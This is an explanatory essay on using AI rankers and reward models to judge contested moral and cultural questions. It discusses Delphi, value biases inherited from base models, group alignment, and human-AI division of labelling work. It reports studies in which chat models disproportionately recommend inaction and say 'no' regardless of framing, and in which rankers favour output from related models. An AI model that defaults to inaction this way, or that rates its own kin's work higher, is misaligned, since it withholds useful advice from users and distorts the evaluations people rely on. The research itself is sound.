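If the model has information about the person asking, the developer doesn't have to combine the groups. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) have a language model score each answer on six moral values, including care, fairness and loyalty, and pick the answer closest to the person's own profile. For example, an answer that urges confession might score 0.9 for fairness and 0.3 for loyalty, and one that urges secrecy 0.2 and 0.8. If a woman's profile is 0.5 for fairness and 0.9 for loyalty, its distance is 0.72 from confession and 0.32 from secrecy, so the method recommends secrecy. If her profile is 0.9 and 0.4, it recommends confession.

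Annotators can still disagree about whether an answer reflects a particular value. To build their test labels, Adams and colleagues scored each of three annotators' judgments on a value as +1, 0 or −1 and added the scores, so that conflicting judgments would cancel out. An answer that one annotator considers caring, another uncaring and a third neither therefore gets the same middle score as an answer that has nothing to do with care.

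In the Supreme Court study, Zheng and colleagues asked models how an unnamed judge would decide a case. Without further information, the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, so they were right about only 9% of the dissenters. After reading a profile of the judge's legal philosophy, they were right about 41% of the dissenters, but their accuracy on judges who wrote majority opinions fell from 91% to 83%. The models may have remembered some outcomes, which would inflate the figures for the majority. Even so, the profiles only partly corrected the models' tendency to predict the majority's answer.

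A profile gives the woman with the secret the advice she already leans towards, and it leaves out her brother's wife, who has more at stake. A developer also has to decide which groups to count. Dividing people by country would miss disagreements within every family, and even a group that votes 90/10 has a minority who disagree.

The last remedy changes the answers instead of the labels. The model could set out both positions, explain what each depends on, and help the woman decide. In the table above, such an answer was nobody's favourite, but neither group strongly disliked it. Such an answer can also reveal disagreement caused by missing facts. For example, some raters who favour secrecy may assume that the affair is over, and would change their minds if they learned it was still going on. Bao and colleagues separate conflicts of values from ambiguity, where a model should ask before advising.

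Models don't reliably respond well to disputed questions without training. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement or missing information and gave them to four models. Only 14% of the responses acknowledged the difficulty and handled it properly, or 27% counting partial successes. The prompts were synthetic and the researchers present the test as a pilot, so these rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. A developer who wants answers that set out several positions would probably have to add them to the candidates and tell the ranker when to prefer them.

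It is hard to know when a model should be neutral. Radharapu and colleagues caution that a lack of consensus doesn't always call for neutrality. Laws on alcohol differ around the world, for example, and a developer in one country may want its model to take a definite position. People may also disagree about whether a question is open at all, as with one in the benchmark about whether Adam and Eve were historical figures. A model trained to balance every question on which people disagree would present the case against vaccinating a child, or against equal rights for a minority, as one respectable view among others. Xu's result suggests a partial solution: before any ranking, ask in a separate conversation whether the question has two serious sides, though someone would still have to decide which sides are serious.

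### Whether predicting a judgement justifies making it

Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, provoked an early argument about who should make such decisions. Users typed in a situation and got a short verdict such as "it's rude". Its developers had trained it on 1.7 million judgements, about 1.5 million of them derived from the rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101. Delphi could respond to context, calling it wrong to kill a bear, okay to kill one to save a child, and wrong to kill one to please a child. Other verdicts were absurd. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but considered $15 billion wasteful. Users also drew out racist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the website had a disclaimer.

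Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, developed a criticism that they had first published in 2021 as *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They weren't interested in fixing the odd verdicts. In their view such a system is "unsafe at any accuracy". Applied to rankers, their argument has three premises:

1. A model can predict what people judge.
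2. Successful prediction gives the model no authority to decide what is right.
3. Training on the model's verdicts decides the question anyway.

If all three are true, a developer who trains a model on a ranker's judgments about the brother's secret has decided the question for everyone who asks the model, and had no right to do so.

The first premise is largely true of majority opinion on familiar cases. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Those examples came from the same pool of mostly white and educated Americans as the training data, and some of the source datasets had excluded controversial cases. More recent general models do well without training on such data. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet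 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority's moral label 88 to 89% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (88%).

That comparison makes the models look slightly better than they are, since a majority is easier to match than an individual. The models also gave different moral grounds than people did for the same labels, so they may not agree with people in cases where those grounds support different labels. Models also predict people's judgments less well on subjective standards. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models scored answers about culture. Their agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with one another on the quality of the work, but only 58% and 66% as high on two subjective standards.

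Talat and colleagues argue that even if a model predicted moral judgements well, it would be imitating one population at one time. They discuss a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close to the truth. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. Moral questions have no such measurement, and the average view can be indefensible. Much of Europe's population holds prejudices against Roma people, and a model trained on a representative sample of Europeans could learn them. Most people once accepted slavery, and attitudes changed because a minority was able to argue against it. Talat and colleagues call a moral system inferred from majority opinion "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to take part or object.

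This premise seems right, but it also applies to people's labels. The crowdworkers who choose between confession and secrecy have no more authority over the woman's decision than a ranker does, and averaging their choices doesn't create any. Talat and colleagues see a difference in accountability, because a person, unlike a model, can in principle answer for a judgement. In practice, though, nobody asks an anonymous rater to defend a label. The objection is therefore best understood as an objection to settling contested questions by aggregating labels, whether they come from people or models. Rankers make it more pressing because they make such labels easy to produce.

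Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi models what particular people judge, and that they publish its training data without endorsing the judgements in it. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could discover people's moral principles by studying their judgements of many cases. They argue that learning from examples leaves developers less room to impose their own values than starting from a few chosen rules. Rawls later added that principles of justice must also correct common judgements, a back-and-forth process called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept this and say that Delphi completes only the first half of the process.

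The researchers' own tests of Delphi show why crowd judgements need correcting. When given about 8,000 statements that some group of people has a particular human right, Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often when the group was poor or homeless. It also treated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although people there consider it unclean. Further training on examples about social justice cut the share of rights statements it rejected to 0.7%. In a separate version, the researchers combined Delphi's predictions with ten written moral principles. These changes are improvements, and others can criticise them because they are public. But somebody still had to choose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the standard and decide which crowd judgements it should overrule, a choice the researchers can defend with reasons in a way they can't defend the crowd's verdicts.

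The two sides differ most on the third premise. Talat and colleagues argue that a system which answers "it's wrong" is telling people what to do, whatever its developers intended. Jiang and colleagues could reply that the wording is shorthand for "our participants would call this wrong", and a website could display that longer wording. This reply is harder to accept because they also use Delphi to choose among the sentences that a story-writing model proposes. People rated the resulting stories as more caring and fair. In that role, Delphi's predictions determine what another model writes instead of describing anyone's morality.

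A ranker used to train a model has the same role. Suppose a developer uses it only to predict which answer most people would prefer, and it correctly predicts that 60% would urge the brother to confess. The developer then turns that prediction into a preference pair with confession marked as better. The pair doesn't record that this was only a majority preference, and the model learns to recommend confession. The premise is weaker if the developer uses the prediction in another way, for instance to find questions on which the model should set out both sides. In that case the developer makes the decision, and other people can ask the developer for reasons.

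Talat and colleagues would prefer machines with safety features to machines that make moral judgements. They compare these features to seat belts, which protect people without understanding ethics. Delphi could easily have avoided moral judgements, because nobody needed a website that makes them. Avoiding them is harder for a chat model, because people will ask it about their brothers and their marriages whether or not its developer trained it for that. Refusing to answer also has an effect, since it leaves the woman's secret in place for now.

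## The ranker's own values and preferences

When people split over whether the woman should reveal her brother's affair, a ranker still has to pick an answer. If neither the prompt nor the preference data settles the choice, it depends on leanings from the ranker's earlier training. Some of these come from the text used to train the model at first, and others from the later training that turns it into a chatbot. Rankers can also favour text that they or related models wrote.

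### Freedom and love

Developers usually build a reward model by adapting an existing language model to give scores and training it on preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the original model's values remain after that training.

Their method, exhaustive token search, starts with a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward model scores every token in its fixed vocabulary of words and parts of words as an answer, and the researchers then sort the scores. In earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

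In a broader comparison, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. To save computation, they scored only words from lists compiled by psychologists. Some words concern agency, or individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and others concern communion, or relationships ("love", "family"). They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

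When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when it asked for the worst thing, so the scores reflect more than a general liking for certain words. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a medium effect. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, a gap of 0.4 means that a random score from the higher group beats one from the lower group 61% of the time, so the two families overlap considerably. On average, the Llama-based models' ten favourite tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models' included five communion words and no agency words.

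Results for other moral vocabulary were less clear. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma-based models did, both when asked for the best thing and when asked for the worst. The Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher on both questions. If these differences reflected real differences in values, they should have reversed between the two questions, as the difference for words about care did.

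The split between agency and communion already exists in the underlying language models. To show this, the researchers used the mathematics of RLHF in reverse. If training with a reward can turn one model into another, then the difference between any two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ defines an implied reward:

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

Here $c(x)$ depends only on the question, so it doesn't affect the order of the answers. The raw ratio exaggerates differences between tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the token's average probability under the two models:

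$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_1 + \pi_2)\,\log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}$$

A junk token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9 but an $M$ of only 0.0000035. If the probability of "Love" falls from 50% to 10%, its $M$ is −0.48. The researchers compared every Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 model, for a total of 21 pairings. In every pairing, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" when moving from Gemma to Llama, and the gap generally grew with model size.

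More preference data reduces the inherited difference, but slowly. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection suggested that about 100,000 were needed to mitigate it. Even that was too few for a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did. Two reward models from another developer still differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. That developer's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, so it may also preserve more of its values.

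These are large numbers for a specialised ranker. CRISP, the cultural experiment described earlier, trained its reward models on at most about 28,000 pairs.

A preference between single words doesn't show which advice a ranker will favour. Both answers about the brother's secret concern relationships, so a preference for "love" could support either. Developers could test rankers more directly by training reward models from two different base models on the same pairs, then comparing their rankings on contested questions. They should also train the same base model twice with different random settings to measure how often rankings differ by chance. Any disagreement beyond that rate would come from the choice of base model.

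### Which groups reward models match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models' opinions with those of survey respondents. The main test used 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with answers from 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. Seven open reward models scored every possible answer $c$ to each question $q$, and Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 1:

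$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Elle then compared these shares with the proportion of each group that had chosen each answer. For ordered answers, the match on one question is

$$A = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $W$ is the average number of steps that opinion has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose there are four options, from "very good" to "very bad", and a reward model scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. Its shares are about 37%, 37%, 13% and 13%. If a group's answers divide 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, opinion has to move an average of 0.96 steps out of a possible 3, so the match is 0.68.

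How closely the reward models matched people overall depended mainly on the model. On questions from PRISM, where Elle used a different distance measure, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was more consistent, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They poorly matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The order was very similar across models for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but there was almost no consistency in whether citizens or non-citizens were matched better (0.05).

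The method may partly explain the poor match with people at the political extremes. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the answers will give each one a similar share. Those even shares are closer to the responses of a divided group than to those of a group that mostly chooses the same end of the scale, so the model will seem to match moderates even if it favors none of the answers. Comparing each result with perfectly even shares would show how much of the pattern comes from this effect.

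Elle also tried to steer the reward models by describing a person from the target group, telling the model to answer as such a person, or adding a survey question whose answer revealed the person's group. The effect sizes were only 0.06 to 0.15, and most models matched the target groups better without the added text. When five of the models were tested for stereotyping, steering made two more likely to reward stereotyped sentences and one less likely.

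Elle ran these models in 2024, and the largest had 13 billion parameters. A current chat model used as a ranker may respond better to such instructions. But Khan and colleagues also found that chat models prompted to answer as people from particular countries still gave answers far from those people's views.

### A stronger preference for inaction

People often judge harm from an action more harshly than the same harm from doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found it in language models too. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), they gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break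 a moral rule.

A second study reworded the dilemmas without changing their logic. The models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while people did not. According to the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was an exception to this second bias. Both biases appeared again with everyday disputes from r/AmITheAsshole.

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, while the pretrained version and one trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. Chatbot training therefore seems to have introduced these biases, whereas the split between "freedom" and "love" was present before it. 404 Media quotes the paper's warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers can be a bad guide to moral AI. Ordinary preference ratings are also poorly suited to catching such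 a bias, because a rater who sees one cautious answer can't tell that the model would give the opposite advice if the question were worded differently.

A reworded pair of questions can reveal this. Suppose the woman asks whether to send her brother's wife a message about the affair. In a second version, she has already scheduled the message and asks whether to cancel it. Answering "no" both times keeps the secret in the first case and reveals it in the second, so the two answers don't express a consistent view about honesty or loyalty. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, turned existing dilemmas into 218 such pairs and tested thirteen models. These are eight of the results:

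| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% |

Larger models in the same family showed less of the bias, but it persisted in newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6. Grok 4.3 more often showed the opposite bias, favouring action in both versions. None of the thirteen models tested is among the strongest current models.

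These percentages overstate how common the bias is, because the researchers kept only dilemmas that divided five simulated philosophers. The table's last four models and DeepSeek Chat averaged 17% on these dilemmas but 8% on a random sample of the full set. The study didn't include people, so it can't show whether newer models still prefer inaction more than people do. "No" also always meant inaction, so a model that simply tends to say "no" would get the same result. To separate a preference for inaction from a tendency to say "no", a developer could have the ranker compare advice to act with advice to leave things alone, in both versions of the situation.

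Prompt wording made a large difference. Averaged over eight models, step-by-step reasoning before the answer cut the share of double "no" answers from 30% to 14%, and having the model state a general moral principle first cut it to 21%. Both prompts also increased the share of double "yes" answers, from 6% to 14% and 11% respectively. Two other prompts, which had the model give a tentative answer before considering the opposite case, raised the share of double "no" answers to 40% and 57%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model's later reasoning may defend its first answer. A ranking prompt should therefore ask for reasons before any verdict, although the principle-first prompt did this and still raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of double "no" answers from 49% to 90%.

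*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* gave 52 models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters were fairly close to human judgement, but updates to a model didn't necessarily bring it closer. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models on dilemmas involving protected attributes, across 50,400 trials. All nine showed significant biases, and the open models favoured marginalised groups more strongly.

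### Rewarding related models

Self-preference, a ranker's tendency to favour its own writing or that of related models, is hard to measure because the ranker's own answers may really be better. A fair test compares the ranker's scores with people's:

$$\text{self-preference} = (\text{own} - \text{other})_{\text{ranker}} - (\text{own} - \text{other})_{\text{people}}$$

On the hard scenes in the SOTOPIA-π study, GPT-4 scored itself 0.6 points higher than people did, but it scored the trained Mistral model 1.4 points higher than they did. Relative to human scores, GPT-4 therefore favoured the Mistral model over itself by about 0.8 points. The Mistral model had learned from conversations that GPT-4 had scored highly, so it may have picked up habits that GPT-4 overrates.

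*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes self-preference, a bias in the evaluator, from preference leakage, a flaw in the experiment. Leakage occurs when the same or related models are used for both training labels and evaluation, and it can produce gains that disappear under an independent evaluator.

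Nahhas and colleagues avoided this by using a different model family for each role. The task was to choose culturally fitting children's stories. Gemma 2 9B wrote stories for 343 combinations of age, moral and culture, and the researchers kept 33,052 stories. Llama 3.1 8B scored them from 1 to 5 to provide training labels. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese developer 01.AI, also scored them, but the researchers used its scores only for the final evaluation.

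One example uses a prompt for a story about generosity in an Arab setting. In the first story, a boy eats hummus in the desert and gives someone a high five. In the second, a host keeps insisting while a guest refuses three times. A ranker that matches keywords ranks the first story higher, but the second shows generosity through a custom, much like the host's insistence in Iran.

The researchers scored each method's top five stories against the best possible five, according to Yi. A perfect choice scores 1.

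| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.571 |
| Keyword matching | 0.615 |
| Llama's scores used directly | 0.689 |
| Large ranker trained on Llama's scores | 0.577 |
| Smaller ranker trained to imitate the large one | 0.771 |

The third row is the most informative. Ranking stories by Llama's scores beat random order by 0.118 when Yi did the grading, so the two models' scores for which stories fit the culture agreed modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.33. These figures cover only the 17,965 stories that both models scored validly. Llama failed to give a valid score for 33% of the stories and Yi for 26%, and the excluded stories may differ from the rest.

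The last row is harder to trust. The smaller ranker learned from Llama, a larger model that barely beat random order, yet it ranked better than Llama did. Nahhas and colleagues argue that its limited capacity filtered out Llama's quirks. But they also describe it as an off-the-shelf model that was not fine-tuned on these stories. The ranker's reported gain over random order is 0.200 in the main results and 0.384 in the significance tests.

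The design avoids the most direct form of leakage but doesn't measure how large the effect would have been. To measure it, a developer could have the labelling model and an unrelated model each compare the policy's answers from before training with its answers from after. If the labelling model chose the new answers 70% of the time and the unrelated model 58%, the 12-point difference would be a rough estimate of the leakage, though the two models could also differ for other reasons.

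### Errors that both models share

Nahhas and colleagues checked the method on 500 examples from Moral Stories, a dataset of stories written by people. Llama and Yi scored how well each action fitted the stated norm, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 on the 469 examples that both scored. On SSGEN, another story dataset, the correlation was only 0.05.

The researchers treat the first result as evidence that their method matches human norms, but it measures only the agreement between the two models. Moral Stories already labels which actions follow the norm, so the researchers could have compared each model's answers with those labels. They acknowledge that Llama and Yi probably share training data and social assumptions, but argue that the SSGEN result shows this common background isn't enough to produce agreement. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the models are right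 when they do agree.

A small calculation shows how misleading agreement can be. Suppose two rankers each choose the better of two answers 80% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
| Only one right | 32% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 15% |
| Rankers agree | 68% | 90% |
| Agreed verdicts that are right | 94% | 83% |

Rankers that share errors agree more often, but the verdicts they agree on are less reliable. A developer can tell whether rankers share errors only by comparing their verdicts with an outside standard, such as labels from local people.

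Cultural stereotypes are a likely source of errors that models share. For a story about kindness in an "African" setting, Llama's scores favoured a version in which a village boy breaks his bread in half and children eat together under a big tree. Nahhas and colleagues present this as an example of communal sharing customs. A reader in Lagos or Nairobi might call it a cliché, and a second model trained on similar text could easily miss that. The study also treats Africa as a single culture.

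Having several models discuss the answers can create a new leaning. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested groups of three on dilemmas that involve harming someone personally. It reports that every model was more willing to accept harm for a greater benefit in a group than alone, as people are in group discussions. A panel that votes without discussion would avoid this shift, but any errors its members share would remain.

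### One ranker for many chat models

If many developers use the same ranker, its leanings can spread to all their chat models. Suppose ten developers use ten independent rankers, each equally likely to favour confession or secrecy, and each chat model learns its ranker's preference. The chance that all ten models give the same advice is about one in 500. If the developers shared a single ranker, all ten models would give the same advice, and someone who wanted a second opinion couldn't get a different one by switching models.

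In practice, separate rankers aren't fully independent, as Elle's correlation of 0.67 between reward models indicates. Chat models trained with the same ranker still differ, because each starts from its own base model and the usual training penalty limits how far training can move it from there.

Chat models already lack variety in some respects. Zhang and colleagues found, for example, that the models seldom wrote replies that leaned towards traditional values. But the study did not test whether rankers had caused the similarity, which could also come from shared training text or similar instructions to human raters.

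Sharing a ranker may make chat models more alike than human feedback would, but this is still a conjecture. To test it, researchers could train several base models with one shared ranker, train copies of them with different rankers or with feedback from different groups of people, and compare how much the models' advice varies. Testing whether users' own moral views grow more alike as a result would require following people over time.

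Human feedback can be narrow too. Anthropic's public dataset and Social Chemistry 101 each came from fewer than 150 people, and every model trained on them learns those people's tastes. A ranker that has learned from text by millions of people could know more about Iranian hospitality than either group, so replacing human raters with a ranker doesn't necessarily reduce variety.

But even a small group of raters usually includes people who disagree, so their labels on dilemmas like the brother's secret will be mixed. A single ranker with a consistent leaning would decide nearly all those dilemmas the same way.

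## Dividing the work between the ranker and people

People can't label a million comparisons, and a ranker that labels them alone will settle close cases according to its own leanings. A developer therefore has to decide which judgements to ask people for. A few Iranians can describe taarof for the ranker, but no description settles whether the woman should reveal her brother's affair, so people have to decide how the model should answer her. The following steps divide the work accordingly:

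1. Sort the questions by what would settle them: a fact about a custom, a written norm, or a choice between values.
2. Ask people from each culture to write or check its norms, and ask people to decide how the model should handle choices between values.
3. Have the ranker label everything else. Use another model to flag questions on which cultures probably differ, and give those to people from the cultures concerned.
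4. Have people label a random sample too, including questions that the model didn't flag.
5. Use the random sample to correct the ranker's labels, and record how each label came about so that people can check it.

### Labels that change when a culture is missing

The best evidence on which questions need people from several cultures comes from safety ratings. Saakyan and colleagues took eight safety datasets and predicted each rating from the severity of the item, the strictness of the rater, and the rater's age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. They then added the rater's cultural zone, a group of countries whose people give similar answers to the World Values Survey. This improved the predictions in six datasets. Of the remaining two, one had 97% of its raters in a single zone, and the other had only raters who lived in Britain or the United States.

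On average, adding the zone explained only 4.6% of the differences between raters that remained after accounting for demographics. People from the same zone still differ a great deal, so one rater can't represent a culture.

Even a small average effect can change the label on particular items. To count these, Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four quadrants, according to whether their people lean towards traditional or secular values and towards survival (economic and physical security) or self-expression. If $k$ of a quadrant's $n$ raters call an item unsafe, the probability that most people in the quadrant would do so is

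$$H_q = P(\theta_q > 0.5), \qquad \theta_q \sim \text{Beta}(1+k,\ 1+n-k)$$

The probability that only quadrant $q$ would call the item unsafe is then

$$S_q = H_q \prod_{q' \neq q} (1 - H_{q'})$$

An item counts as culturally sensitive if $S_q$ is above 0.5 for one quadrant. One comment called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting. All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did. $H$ is 0.98 for the first quadrant and 0.002 for the second, which gives an $S$ of 0.98.

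About 10% of items were culturally sensitive, and the rate was 11 to 14% in the four largest datasets that allowed the comparison. A developer who left out the one quadrant that objected to these items would label them safe.

The 10% figure depends on a lenient threshold. If two of the three raters in one quadrant object and none of the eight raters in each other quadrant do, $S$ is 0.68, so two objections are enough to classify an item as culturally sensitive. With a threshold of 0.7, the average rate falls to about 3%. A developer who repeats the analysis could shuffle the raters among the quadrants and count again to see how many items are classified as culturally sensitive by chance.

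It's also debatable whether labelling these items safe is always a mistake. Calling it a mistake assumes that one quadrant's objection should decide the matter, which people who want to criticise the Church would dispute. Developers can use the method to identify whom to ask, but someone still has to decide whose answer should prevail.

### Imitating raters and finding disagreements

Asking a model to imitate the missing raters would be cheaper than recruiting them. Saakyan and colleagues tested how well four models could predict whether each quadrant would call an item unsafe. They fine-tuned two small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on part of the ratings, and prompted GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash with descriptions of the four quadrants.

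On two datasets, the models beat a rule that calls everything unsafe, but they don't consistently beat it on D3, the only one of the three with raters from all four quadrants. The rule's F1 score is 0.53 in D3's secular, survival quadrant and 0.68 in its traditional, self-expression quadrant. All four models scored about the same or lower in both. Larger models might do better, but these results give developers no reason to replace the raters.

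Finding the items on which quadrants disagree is easier, because the model doesn't have to predict who would object. Saakyan and colleagues fine-tuned the two small models to separate D3's 485 culturally sensitive items from 485 that every quadrant considered safe. On test items, Gemma had an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. These scores are modest, since flagging every item would score 0.67 on this balanced test. Only Gemma's lead over that score was statistically significant.

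Models trained on D3 also didn't reliably find sensitive items in two other datasets, and models trained to recognise plainly unsafe content didn't find the sensitive items in D3. So a developer can't rely on an existing safety filter for this triage and will probably need human labels from the new set of questions first.

Triage by quadrant may also miss differences between neighbouring countries, because a quadrant can contain countries from very different cultural zones. For example, a model trained on disagreements between quadrants may not flag a question about taarof if Iran's neighbours in the same quadrant take refusals literally.

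### A budget for 10,000 questions

Suppose a developer has 10,000 questions for ranking, and cultures would rank the answers differently on 1,000 of them. That 1,000 comes from applying the 10% rate for safety ratings to advice, where the true rate could be higher or lower. The number of questions that go to people depends on the triage model's recall, the share of sensitive questions it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged questions that are sensitive. Saakyan and colleagues report only an F1 of 0.72, which combines the two, so the simplest assumption is that both are 0.72.

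With equal numbers of sensitive and safe items, this means the model flags 72 of every 100 sensitive items and 28 of every 100 safe ones. The developer's set, however, has 1,000 sensitive questions and 9,000 others. The model flags 720 of the sensitive questions and 2,520 of the others, so people receive 3,240 questions, of which only 22% are sensitive. The model misses the other 280 sensitive questions. A developer who expected 72% precision on the full set would have planned for only 1,000 flagged questions.

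Other combinations of recall and precision also give an F1 of 0.72:

| Recall | Precision on the balanced test | Questions sent to people | Sensitive questions found | Sensitive questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 1,200 | 600 | 400 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 3,240 | 720 | 280 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 6,300 | 900 | 100 |

At the same F1, people can therefore have as few as 1,200 questions to label or as many as 6,300. Developers can usually choose a point in this range by changing the model's confidence threshold for flagging a question, and they should weigh the harm of missing a question against the cost of a human label.

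In the middle case, triage is clearly better than chance, since 3,240 questions picked at random would include only 324 sensitive ones. If each question needs three raters from each quadrant, the minimum in Saakyan and colleagues' analysis, triage reduces the number of ratings from 120,000 to 38,880. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the calculation treats all 9,000 other questions like items that every quadrant considers safe. Some would be plainly harmful, and a triage model trained on sensitive items tends to flag those too.

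### Why people still need a random sample

If people see only the flagged questions, the developer can't find out how many sensitive ones the model missed. In the middle case, 6,760 questions go unflagged, and 280 of them, or 4.1%, are sensitive. Suppose people label a random sample of 500 unflagged questions and find 21 sensitive ones. The true share is then probably between 2.8% and 6.3%, so the developer can estimate, though only roughly, that the model missed about 190 to 430 sensitive questions.

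The sample can also reveal kinds of disagreement that the triage model never learned. Only 12 of D3's 485 sensitive items drew objections from the secular, survival quadrant alone, so a model trained on them has had very few examples of what that quadrant finds offensive. If most of the 21 missed questions concern funerals, for example, the developer can add them to the triage model's training data.

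Checking only the flagged questions can also mislead a developer about the ranker's overall error rate. If the ranker disagrees with people on 30% of the flagged questions and 5% of the others, its error rate over the full set is 13%, but the developer would estimate 30%. A developer can get the right figure by collecting human labels on both groups and weighting each group's error rate by its share of the full set.

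### Correcting a biased ranker with a few human labels

People's labels on a random sample can be used to correct the ranker's results as well as measure its errors. Suppose a ranker compares 10,000 pairs of answers about Iranian dinners and ranks the answer that insists above the one that accepts a refusal in 55% of them. Iranians and the ranker then both label another 500 random pairs. The Iranians prefer insisting in 65% of these and the ranker picks it in 55%, and in every disagreement the ranker picks accepting the refusal. Adding the ten-point difference to the ranker's original 55% gives a corrected estimate of 65%.

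The 500 human labels alone would give the same estimate, but with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points instead of 1.4 with the correction. Reaching 1.4 without the ranker would take about 1,100 human labels. The correction helps only if the ranker is fairly good. If the ranker disagreed with people at random on 40% of pairs, the standard error after correction would be 2.8 points, and the developer would do better to use the human labels alone.

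Xia and colleagues apply this idea to training. Their method, Debiased Direct Preference Optimization or DDPO, starts with the ordinary DPO loss on the ranker's labels. It then subtracts an estimate of the error that those labels introduce:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\hat z_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell(\hat z_j) - \ell(z_j)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair, $\hat z$ is the ranker's label and $z$ is the human one. The first sum covers the $N$ pairs that only the ranker labelled, and the second covers the $n$ pairs with both labels. The bracket is zero when the ranker and the person agree. When they disagree, it removes the effect of the ranker's label and adds the effect of the person's.

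The weight $w_j$ is needed when different models wrote the two sets of answers. If the model that wrote the large set is twice as likely to write the first answer in a pair as the model that wrote the human-labelled set, and three times as likely to write the second, the pair gets a weight of 6. This only works if the human-labelled set includes every kind of answer that appears in the large one. For example, weighting can't correct for insisting answers if people labelled none of them.

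The theory behind DDPO also assumes that scores follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the ranker rarely disagrees with people. One part of the error grows with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate of disagreement and $n$ is the number of human labels, so halving the rate of disagreement reduces that part as much as doubling the number of labels.

In most of their tests, Xia and colleagues simulated a poor ranker by reversing a random 40% of the labels and then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. In another test, they used a weak model as the ranker and a stronger model in place of people. The table shows how often each policy's answers won against a fixed set of comparison answers.

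| Task | Source of the "human" labels | DPO on the mixed labels | DDPO | DPO with every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
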